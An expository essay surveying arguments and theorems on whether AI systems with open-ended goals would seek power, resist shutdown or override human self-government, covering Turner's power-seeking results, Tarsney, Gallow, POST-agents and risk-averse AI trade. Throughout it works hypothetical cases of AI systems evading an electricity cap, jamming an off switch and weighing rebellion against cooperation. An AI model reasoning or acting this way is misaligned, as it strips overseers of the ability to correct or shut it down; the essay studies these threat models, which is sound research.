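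As Bales uses the term, an agent with a narrow goal also ignores tiny gains in the probability of success. The million-paperclip system pursues such gains, so its goal isn't narrow, even though it has a definite limit. The adviser's goal is narrow, and the adviser has little use for a power station that would take years to build or for control of an assembly that won't meet until Tuesday.

Many narrow systems might still have the effect of a broad one, for example by coordinating. Suppose a company runs a new copy of the adviser every minute, and each copy leaves notes for the next. If the notes list which regulators are causing trouble and whom to lobby, the series could pursue a plan for years, even though no copy has a goal that extends beyond its own minute. Something must make the copies cooperate, however. If it is the company's own instructions, the broad goal belongs to the company.

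Bales suggests another way narrow systems might come to cooperate. If seizing control of civilisation were easy enough, they could sign a binding contract to seize it together and use it to promote all their goals. Signing might be the easiest way for each system to achieve even a small goal. He notes that this assumes a lot about how much power the systems have and how well they can coordinate. They would also need time to carry out the plan, and the trading adviser has only a minute.

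Narrow systems could also leave people with little influence over how their society develops, even without coordinating, if thousands of them each make one small decision that people used to make, in hiring, lending or planning. People might lose self-government this way, but no system would have an open-ended goal and no group of systems would be acting as though it had one, so the argument from open-ended goals would not explain the loss.

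### Limits on means

The goal premise also requires that nothing else the AI system values outweighs its open-ended goal. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he is not willing to throw them aside "even for great instrumental gain".

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same point about an agent's whole set of final goals. Staying switched on helps a system to calculate digits of pi. But if the system also has the goal of respecting what people want, and they have just asked it to switch itself off, staying on helps with one goal and works against the other. Nobody can predict what it will do without knowing what else it values and how much. Thorstad compares this to a walk on which his dog picks up something disgusting. The dog wants to eat it, but when Thorstad tells him to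 drop it, he prefers to drop it. Thorstad adds that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but will not eat him.

The reply is that a scruple that restrains an agent when little is at stake may not restrain it when there is much more to gain. When the pi system counted overriding an elected assembly as a loss of 100 units, it obeyed the electricity cap, which was worth 10 units. But suppose a successful evasion would bring in 1,000 units instead of 100. If the chance of success is still 60 per cent and failure still brings in 2 units, evasion is worth 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 2 − 100, or 500.8 units, far more than obeying. Evasion becomes the better option once success is worth more than 182 units. If every extra digit is worth as much as the last, a large enough gain will outweigh any scruple of finite, fixed strength.

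Thorstad calls an agent like this a case of "rapid swamping", in which some achievable amount of a goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He asks why anyone should expect people to build and deploy one. He says an AI system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but very different from an agent with no serious concern for the people it might disempower. He is right about agents that want a limited amount of tea. But if the value of tea has no upper limit, enough tea will eventually outweigh any finite concern for people, even if the agent values each cup only slightly. At a thousandth of a unit per cup, 100,000 cups would offset a 100-unit aversion to disempowering people.

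But a scruple can also grow with the stakes. If a system counted a separate loss for every person it overrode, for each year it did so, taking over a planet would count as a far greater loss than evading one cap. And if further digits are worth less and less to the system, they may never outweigh even a modest scruple.

Some limits on means are prohibitions, which no gain can outweigh. Bales mentions that patterns of reward in training might lead AI systems to develop such restrictions on how they pursue their goals. The designers of a system that would *never* override an elected assembly would still have to decide how it should handle risk. Almost any action has some tiny chance of undermining an assembly, so a system that avoided every such chance could hardly act. If it were allowed to take any action with less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so, it could take a hundred actions that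 each carried a 0.9 per cent chance. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one action undermined the assembly would be about 60 per cent. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the system's plans as a whole rather than to each action separately.

### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

The pi system's reason to resist shutdown comes from a comparison: if it keeps running it will calculate more digits than if it stops. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to train agents that don't make this comparison. He calls each possible course of an agent's life a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent satisfies "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", which has two parts:

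1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST-agent that likes paperclips always prefers a year in which it makes 20 to a year in which it makes 10. It has no preference between a day in which it makes 10 and a year in which it makes a million.

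This differs from ordinary indifference, in which any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. In Thornley's ice cream example, somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer the mint with chips to the plain mint. Numbers can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, while the mint with chips would need a higher number than the plain mint. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Incompleteness about ice cream has limits, since raisins in the mint would make Thornley choose the pistachio, but no improvement, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer a life of one length to a life of another.

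Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The agent behaves roughly as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment. Suppose a paperclip-making agent has a 90 per cent chance of being switched off today, after making 10 paperclips, and a 10 per cent chance of running for a year and making 1,000. It could jam the off switch with one paperclip's worth of wire, which would reverse the two probabilities and leave it with 9 or 999 paperclips. An ordinary maximiser would jam the switch, because that raises the expected number of paperclips from 109 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) to 900 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 999). The POST-agent would leave the switch alone, because jamming it means one fewer paperclip whether the agent runs for a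 day or a year.

A common worry is that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Someone with mint chocolate chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, having no preference between the two, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. Omohundro's argument about going round in circles between cities suggests that a capable system would rewrite itself to remove this weakness. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by sticking to a plan, for example by refusing any swap that would leave it with plain mint when it could have kept the chocolate chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices bind present ones, but Thornley's reply requires only that an agent can do so. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum article with formal results on the question, also rejects the claim that such agents must follow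 plans that are worse than others open to them.

Designers might be able to train such agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) gave lower rewards to agents that kept choosing lives of the same length. Both simple game-playing agents and a language model learned to vary the length in situations they had not met in training. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, because a longer life is often worth having. Suppose an agent can pick up 1 coin before it shuts down, or press a button for extra time and pick up 100. An ordinary agent would press the button, while one that chose each length half the time would average 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against others that live equally long, and they accept that this leaves out the loss. They use this measure because an agent that always chose the longer life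 would also be liable to resist shutdown.

A POST-agent can prefer more paperclips without limit, but the main argument doesn't apply to it as it stands, because the possibility that an assembly might vote to shut it down gives it no reason to make the assembly powerless. However, an assembly can also vote for other restrictions, such as an electricity cap. A cap would reduce the number of digits that a pi-calculating POST-agent could produce in a run of any given length, so the agent still has reason to evade it. The threat of shutdown wouldn't deter it. The ordinary pi system obeys the cap if it has only a 5 per cent chance of evading it successfully, because it would probably lose its future otherwise. The POST-agent ignores how its choice affects that probability. As long as either choice could lead to either length of run, it compares the choices separately for each length. Evading the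 cap yields 100 units rather than 10 if the agent keeps running, and both choices yield 2 if it doesn't, so it evades the cap. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail. People could still switch such an agent off, so they would keep their veto, but they would need to notice the evasion first.

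### Possible goals and trained goals

The claim that almost any open-ended goal leads to conflict could be about the goals an agent could have or the goals training would actually produce. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about possible goals. He says it doesn't cover how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, though he thinks a simple one, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build in than human values.

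Even as a claim about possible goals, "almost any" is hard to make precise. Every open-ended goal without a rule against overriding elected assemblies can be paired with one that adds the rule and is otherwise the same, so simple counting can't show that nearly all goals lack it. The claim is more plausible if it is only about what would help an agent achieve an open-ended goal taken by itself. But agents act on everything they value, so this narrower claim is little use for predicting what they will do.

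Counting possible goals is an even worse guide to what training will produce. Thorstad criticises a model by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its behaviour in training. He asks what you would do if you found somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Most of these options are bad, but that doesn't make you likely to choose one, because what you have learned about theft and cruelty applies to albino snakes too. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly, and he accepts that including more shutdown requests in training might help.

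This is a good objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe ones. Companies have commercial reasons to want systems that keep making money for years, and a system trained to do this might acquire an open-ended goal by design. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly scoped goals. The main argument therefore works best as a conditional claim about a system that has an open-ended goal and nothing to outweigh it. Predicting that people will build such a system requires evidence about how training shapes goals and scruples, which the number of possible goals doesn't provide.

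## Whether most goals give an agent reason to gain power

The resource premise is easy to check for the system that calculates digits of pi, which needs processors and electricity. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and stay switched on, but they argued mainly from examples. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to state the claim exactly and prove it. They have proved only weaker claims, and much of what they have proved depends on what "most goals" means. They use "power" to mean power-to, the ability to bring things about. Whether an agent has to take power from people to gain it is a separate question.

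### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The best-known theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe a world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. An optimal agent always acts to collect as much reward as possible.

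In their main example, the agent starts in a corridor with three exits. The right-hand exit leads to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay at either indefinitely. The left-hand exit leads to a similar room, except that the agent can't stay at the upper spot and has to return to the lower one after each visit. The third exit leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Neither room has a way back to the corridor.

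Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the rewards it collects on the way to a room make no difference. Thorstad assigns rewards of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each spot on the left, 1 for each spot on the right, and 0 for the corridor and the entrances to the rooms. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down, because 3 at every step is the best it can do. But if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s on the right, the agent goes right instead.

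The theorem's "most reward functions" refers to swaps like this one. Take any reward function, list every reward function that results from rearranging its numbers among the states, and count how many favour each action. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote. If the zeros stay where they are, there are 30 different ways to arrange Thorstad's other five numbers:

| Where the 3 is | Arrangements | Best action |
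|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shut down in all 6 |
| Lower left spot | 6 | Go left in all 6 |
| Upper left spot | 6 | Go left in 3, tie in 3 |
| Either right spot | 12 | Go right in all 12 |

The ties arise because the agent can collect a reward at the upper left spot only every other step. If the lower spot has a 2, the agent averages 2.5 and left is still best. If it has a 1, the average is 2, the same as in the right-hand room. So right wins 12 arrangements, left wins 9 and shutdown wins 6, although the original rewards favoured shutdown.

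Right can't lose to left in such a vote, whatever numbers we start with. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, so whenever left is best, swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right makes right best. Different arrangements remain different after this swap, so every vote for left has its own matching vote for right. Right also picks up some extra votes, because the agent can stay at the upper spot there. In symbols, for every reward function R:

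number of rearrangements of R in which only right is optimal ≥ number in which only left is optimal

("Only" here is relative to the other room.) This holds however much the agent cares about the future. The shutdown result is more limited, because Turner and colleagues prove it for agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such an agent can stay for ever in shutdown or in any of three other places in this world. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no tendency to avoid shutdown, since each exit leads to just one next state. The theorem therefore applies best to patient agents, which suits an argument about goals with no end date.

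Turner and colleagues also give a measure of power. It is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could go on to collect from a state, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. For a very patient agent, the lower left spot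 has a power of 7/12.

Sometimes the action that leads to more power is not the best one for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a choice of three final states, and another leads more quickly to a choice of two of the same three. The slower route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is better only when the extra state is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time.

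The theorem applies to larger worlds too. In the video game Pac-Man, turning towards a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other turns leave thousands of ways to carry on. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unlike the game's usual scoring. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. They add that agents can rarely observe everything in real tasks and trained systems are rarely optimal.

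*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality. Its theorem requires only that a decision rule be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. One example is a rule that chooses A if given the number 1 and B if given any number from 2 to 6. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. When a rule can be redirected towards a larger set of outcomes in this way, most of its settings lead there. An agent that picks at random among all the plans that are good enough is also retargetable, so a "good enough" threshold does not by itself remove the tendency. The theorem doesn't apply to a "stubborn" rule that chooses A whatever its settings, because that rule is not retargetable.

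### Power as a set of lotteries

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's success by rewards attached to the states it passes through. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general version of the argument. He assumes a finite number of possible final outcomes and defines a lottery as a list of outcomes with a probability for each. L(A) is the set of lotteries that an agent at position A can bring about through its remaining decisions. A position gives more power when this set is wider.

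Tarsney then asks what a random agent would choose. This agent maximises expected utility, picks at random between equally good options, and has a utility function drawn by chance. The draw meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- No range of utility functions is ruled out in advance.
- The agent has no chance of valuing every outcome equally, since it would then have no goals at all.

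There are several reasonable ways to say that one set of lotteries is wider than another, and Tarsney proves a different result for each:

| Comparison | Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's lotteries in every direction | Certain to choose A |
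| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some outcomes in B's lotteries change places | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some outcomes in B's lotteries change places | More likely to choose A |

Imagine that a vacant plot will become a garden, a library or a car park. From position B the agent can only produce a garden, while from A it can choose between a garden and a library. Leaving aside exact ties, half of all random agents prefer the library, and they choose A. The other half prefer the garden, which they can get from either position, so they pick at random. Agents therefore choose A three times in four. This is an instance of Tarsney's Proposition 1:

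If L(B) ⊂ L(A), then P(agent chooses A) > P(agent chooses B).

Now suppose that from B each outcome has a probability of one third, and that from A the agent can also move up to a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. Take an agent that values the garden at 1, the library at 0.5 and the car park at 0. B is worth 0.5 to it. A is worth 0.6, because the agent can move a tenth from the car park to the garden. Any agent that likes one outcome more than another can gain in the same way, so Proposition 2 is stronger:

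If L(B) lies in the interior of L(A), then P(agent chooses A) = 1.

Such an agent will also accept some risk to gain power. To move from B to A, the agent in the example would accept up to a one in six chance of ending up with the car park, since five sixths of A's 0.6 equals B's 0.5.

Tarsney suggests that these results cover several of the usual instrumental goals. If an agent is destroyed, only one lottery over outcomes is available to it. If it survives, it can presumably bring about that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options, so survival gives it more power. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore the information. Tarsney is less sure about money and computing power, because the claim that they help with every possible end is an idealisation.

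The difficulty is that real choices rarely line up so neatly. Most options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can get round this. Add a playground to the list, so that there are four possible outcomes. From position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. From B, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and minds only the car park, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only the garden, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which position a random agent will probably choose depends on how many agents of each type the draw tends to produce, and Tarsney's conditions leave that open. Proposition 5 follows:

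There is no complete ranking ≿ of positions such that A ≿ B always implies P(agent chooses A) ≥ P(agent chooses B).

A ranking of every position by power will sometimes fail to predict what agents choose, unless it draws on some knowledge of their goals.

The results are more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, easy or hard to please, because an agent with absolute power can pick its favourite outcome. The agent that valued its position at 0.5 would value absolute power at 1, and would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of the car park to get it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an agent that already expected 0.95 would accept a risk of at most 5 per cent. Tarsney thinks that if future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do today, and lose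 a lot by seeking power, the theorems may be of little use in predicting what they will do. For the main argument, then, the size of the system's advantage affects both how strong its reason to seek power is and whether it would succeed.

### Random desires without a survival instinct

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. A number represents how much she likes each way the world might turn out. On average, no world satisfies Sia more than any other, and a world is as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it. We also can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

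Gallow counts Sia's own choice as part of how the world turns out, because she might care about it. For example, if she loves calculating pi, she may not want to stop to dismantle humanity. Under his assumptions, he proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is building a power station and the other is dancing.

With three or more acts to choose from, Sia isn't always equally likely to choose each one. Suppose one act is sure to lead to a particular world, while another could lead to any of four equally likely worlds. The value of the sure act to Sia is a single random number, while the value of the uncertain act is the average of four, which will usually be closer to the middle. The sure act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow proves that if Sia's desires follow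 a bell curve, she is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of the possible worlds, adding them up and taking the square root, which gives 1 for the sure act and 0.5 for the uncertain one. Acquiring resources or technology doesn't obviously score well on this measure. Improving her own mind may even score badly, since Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would decide.

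He finds two further biases when Sia makes a series of choices. The first is towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day for ten days, must take exactly one, and can't go back. If her preferences among the prizes are random, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. The second bias, at least in many simple cases, is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them lets her choose between two of the three possible worlds, so if her preferences among the three are random, she keeps her desires two times in three.

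*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, judges a change of goals by the desires she has beforehand, and an agent that chooses this way will often decide against the change.

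Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, and he shows why with a game of Russian roulette. At each stage Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans takes the safe option at once, and all the others begin with pulling the trigger, so she is much more likely to pull it. Her bias is towards having more choices later, which in this game means risking death.

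He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a bias that made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening would not make extermination likely.

Tarsney's agent tends to choose survival and Gallow's agent, Sia, doesn't, because the two philosophers divide up outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that an agent that survives but does nothing can bring about the same lottery over outcomes as one that is destroyed. Gallow treats the world where Sia survives and does nothing as different from the world where she is destroyed, and she may happen to prefer the second. If every outcome includes the choice that led to it, no two positions share a lottery, and neither inclusion nor interiority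 can hold.

Tarsney's approach fits the pi system better. The pi system values only digits, so it values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of digits, however they came about, and values a world with slightly more digits slightly more. This breaks Gallow's assumption that we can learn nothing about how much Sia values one world from how much Sia values another. In the roulette game, the pi system would take the safe option unless surviving a round brought it extra resources, because each pull of the trigger reduces the number of digits it can expect to calculate by about a sixth. Gallow's result counts strongly against predicting self-protection on the basis of a system's rationality alone, but much less against predicting it when we know the system's goal is to get as much as possible of something.

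### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for most goals, the argument still has to establish Thorstad's two further steps, that many agents will pursue power and that they will do so to a catastrophic degree. Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue what is useful to them. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values his time more than the money. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what it would have to give up, the chance of failure and what else it could do.

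Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow make this step by assuming that agents choose whatever is best by their own measure, taking every drawback into account. The theorem on retargetable rules assumes less, but it still depends on how a rule responds when its settings change. The results concern choices among particular options, and none shows that agents would pursue power no matter what they had to give up. Tarsney's agent always moves to a position that extends its options in every direction if the move requires no sacrifice. Otherwise, its choice depends on its utilities.

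None of the theorems establishes the step from seeking power to catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the result on shutdown doesn't address this step directly. It may explain why a system that was trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why a system would try. On the conjecture about resources, he observes that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales. An agent could also keep its options open without removing people. Gallow points out that other agents tend to force an agent to make more decisions, so a world without people might offer it fewer choices.

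This gap is serious in an argument for existential catastrophe but smaller in an argument about self-government, because people can lose self-government without any wider disaster. A system that could block every attempt to switch it off would already have removed part of the human veto, even if it wanted nothing else. But a reason to avoid shutdown is not the same as a reason to control an assembly, and the theorems don't establish the latter.

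### Dreamland and swapped goals

Thorstad also argues that counting states can prove too much. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and the two rooms still have two spots each. If the only reward is in one of these 104 places, the agent does best by entering Dreamland in 100 of the 104 cases. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, where the agent would only run harmless internal processes.

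A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could easily remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, and care about them no more than about being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states. If 100 states can be worth no more to an agent than one, we have little reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

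The second answer seems right for most of the goals that worry people. The pi system wouldn't enter Dreamland, because counting sheep produces no digits of pi. It would avoid shutdown for the same reason. We know this from its goal, without counting any states.

Thorstad's last objection is that the swaps are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements of rewards. The agent with 3 on shutdown shuts itself down, even though most rearrangements would have led it elsewhere. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to arrange those numbers, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion but, as with the albino snake, would not make Thorstad any more likely to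 choose one. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence with even an imperfect capacity to learn about morality.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that their vote gives equal weight to every rearrangement, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answered that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is true, but a figure based on ignorance should change once there is evidence about how training shapes goals, and that evidence could raise or lower it.

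### What survives the objections

The objection to swaps mainly weakens Turner and colleagues' theorem as a prediction. They also wanted to answer critics who suspected that people worry about power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines to be like humans. The agent in the corridor has no fear of death or love of control, yet most arrangements of its rewards lead it away from shutdown. The theorem still shows that the layout of an agent's options can produce such behaviour without any human-like instinct.

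Tarsney's result on interiority holds up better than results based on counting utility functions, because it applies to every utility function except one that values all outcomes equally. It therefore doesn't matter which one training produces. Similarly, no agent that maximises expected utility would rank absolute power below any other position. But the conditions for these results are rarely met. The results also don't cover agents that object to gaining power as such, whatever it would let them achieve. Tarsney accepts that such an aversion would prevent us from being certain what an agent will choose. But if we know nothing about its goals, he says, a liking for power is just as likely as an aversion to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not.

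If training doesn't produce random desires, Gallow's findings also become less informative, including his failure to find a bias towards survival. Random desires would often lead Sia to play Russian roulette, but we can infer little from that about a system that a company has trained to keep a business running for years. Gallow started from random desires because he was testing Bostrom's argument on its own terms, and he concludes that the dangers of AI call for empirical work on what future systems will want.

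The main argument does not depend on a claim about most goals, because its resource premise has to be true only of the system in question. That premise is true of the pi system and mostly false of the lighthouse system, although both have open-ended goals.

### How a system chooses its plans

Some people who worry about AI have tried to avoid the question of what systems will want by looking at plans. They imagine all the plans that would succeed at some enormously difficult project, such as copying a working human brain into a computer, and argue that carrying out one picked at random would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task itself, whatever the character of the system that performs it.

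Turner has since argued against this view. He points out that it is a claim that most successful *plans* for a single difficult goal are dangerous, which differs from instrumental convergence, the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. He argues that both claims depend on how a system makes decisions. His own results on retargetable rules illustrate this for goals, since they apply to some ways of choosing but not to the stubborn rule. The claim about plans needs an assumption about how the system finds and selects them, even if the assumption is that it picks one at random.

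He compares the situation to standing in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas, with a one-way door into each. The building prevents anyone from having both fruits, but it doesn't determine which door they will choose. Suppose the most reliable plan for a project has a 95 per cent chance of success but overrides an elected assembly, and the best plan that respects the assembly has a 70 per cent chance. The 25-point gap is a fact about the world. A system that chooses only by the chance of success will override the assembly, while one that rules out such plans will accept the lower chance. If there were no gap, any danger would come entirely from how the system chose. If no acceptable plan could succeed, the danger would lie in attempting the project.

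Counting plans can be a good guide to what a system will do, though Turner is right that it can't settle the question. Someone who closes a hatch between two tanks of gas will almost certainly fail to trap 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and opened the hatch at the right moments could do it. Training sorts plans to some extent, as the device sorts particles, by rewarding some and penalising others. How much the number of dangerous plans matters therefore depends on how well that sorting works on plans the system never tried in training.

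## How much further resources are worth to the AI

The resource premise is that more resources keep helping the AI system *substantially* to achieve its goal. Almost any system could use a little more of something, but whether it has reason to fight an elected assembly for it depends on how much the extra would add to what it already has.

### Three value curves

As an AI system gains resources, its success at its goal can increase at a steady rate, increase more and more slowly, or level off beneath a ceiling.

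The value of resources is *linear* if each further unit adds as much as the last. This is true of the system that calculates digits of pi, provided each new processor produces as many digits as the one before.

The value of further resources is *diminishing* if each additional unit adds less than the one before. Suppose a system's goal is to forecast the weather as many days ahead as possible, and each extra day takes ten times as much computing. If one unit of computing is enough to forecast ten days ahead, forecasting eleven days takes ten units and twelve days takes a hundred. (This example ignores the limits on real forecasts.)

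The value is *bounded* if no amount of resources can raise it above some fixed ceiling. Suppose the lighthouse system, which has to keep one lamp lit every night for ever, now tries to make the lamp as reliable as it can. Without spare parts the lamp is sure to fail one day, and each crate of spares halves the chance that it ever fails. The chance that the lamp never fails can approach 100 per cent but cannot exceed it.

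| Units of computing or spares | Digits of pi, in trillions (linear) | Days of forecast (diminishing) | Chance the lamp never fails (bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | Just under 100% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 19 | Just under 100% |

All three goals are open-ended, but the lighthouse system gains almost nothing from more crates after the first hundred. A system can therefore satisfy the goal premise but not the resource premise.

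The shape of the curve also determines which gambles a system will take. Suppose each system can choose between ten units for certain and a coin toss for a hundred units or nothing. The pi system takes the toss, because it would get an average of 50 trillion digits that way and only 10 trillion from the certain option. The forecaster declines, because the certain option gives it eleven days and the toss an average of six. The lighthouse system declines too. Agents like the forecaster and the lighthouse system are *risk-averse in resources*, meaning that they value each further unit less than the one before and so prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

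If each further unit of resources is worth less to an AI but the total value has no ceiling, some prize is large enough to justify any gamble, though that prize may not exist. If the forecaster already had ten days for certain, it would stake them on a 10 per cent chance only if success brought at least a hundred days. That would take 10^90 times as much computing, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. With a 60 per cent chance, it would need just under 17 days, or about 5 million times as much computing, which the solar system might supply. Whether the curve has a ceiling therefore matters less than its shape over the range of resources a system could actually get.

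In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considered an agent that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some number n, for different values of n. If a trillionth of the universe has room for n copies, the agent prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, it takes the gamble. If n is far larger still, it may care mostly about the tiny chance that unknown physics would give it far more room. Salamon suggested that even this agent might be fairly cautious, since a trillion times the resources wouldn't make it a trillion times better at physics experiments.

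### The price of cooperation

Salamon hoped that people could trade with risk-averse AI systems. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill work out what such trade would cost, and propose that companies train their systems to be risk-averse so that it is possible.

In this scenario, an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. If it rebels, it has a probability p of taking everything, an amount W, and otherwise gets nothing. People promise to pay it x if it cooperates, and it expects them to keep that promise with probability q. If they break it, the system gets nothing.

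An agent with a linear curve cooperates if

q × x > p × W, which means x > (p/q) × W.

If a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and the AI is certain to receive what it is promised, people must offer it more than half of everything. If the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, they must offer 98 per cent. Thornley and MacAskill note that such a large offer would be ruinous and might leave the AI well placed to seize the rest, and that the AI might not believe it.

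They then give the system a bounded curve:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, e is about 2.718 and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve has the same shape as the lighthouse system's. When α is 0.01, each additional $69 or so halves the remaining distance to the ceiling of 1.

Having nothing is worth 0 on this scale and having everything is worth almost exactly 1, so rebellion is worth almost exactly p. Cooperation is worth q × (1 − e^(−αx)). The system therefore cooperates if

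q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p.

Dividing by q and rearranging gives e^(−αx) < (q − p)/q. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives the price:

x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

With p at 0.5, q at 0.51 and α at 0.01, the fraction q/(q − p) is 51 and the price is 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill give it as about $394, the smallest whole-dollar offer that works. That offer makes cooperation worth 0.50008, just above the 0.5 that rebellion is worth, while $393 makes it worth 0.49998. Spread over time, $394 comes to a wage of about ten cents a day. The size of the universe does not affect the result, because the system gains almost nothing from anything beyond its first thousand dollars.

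| Chance that rebellion succeeds (p) | Chance that people pay (q) | Price for a linear agent | Price for the curved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% of everything | $12 |
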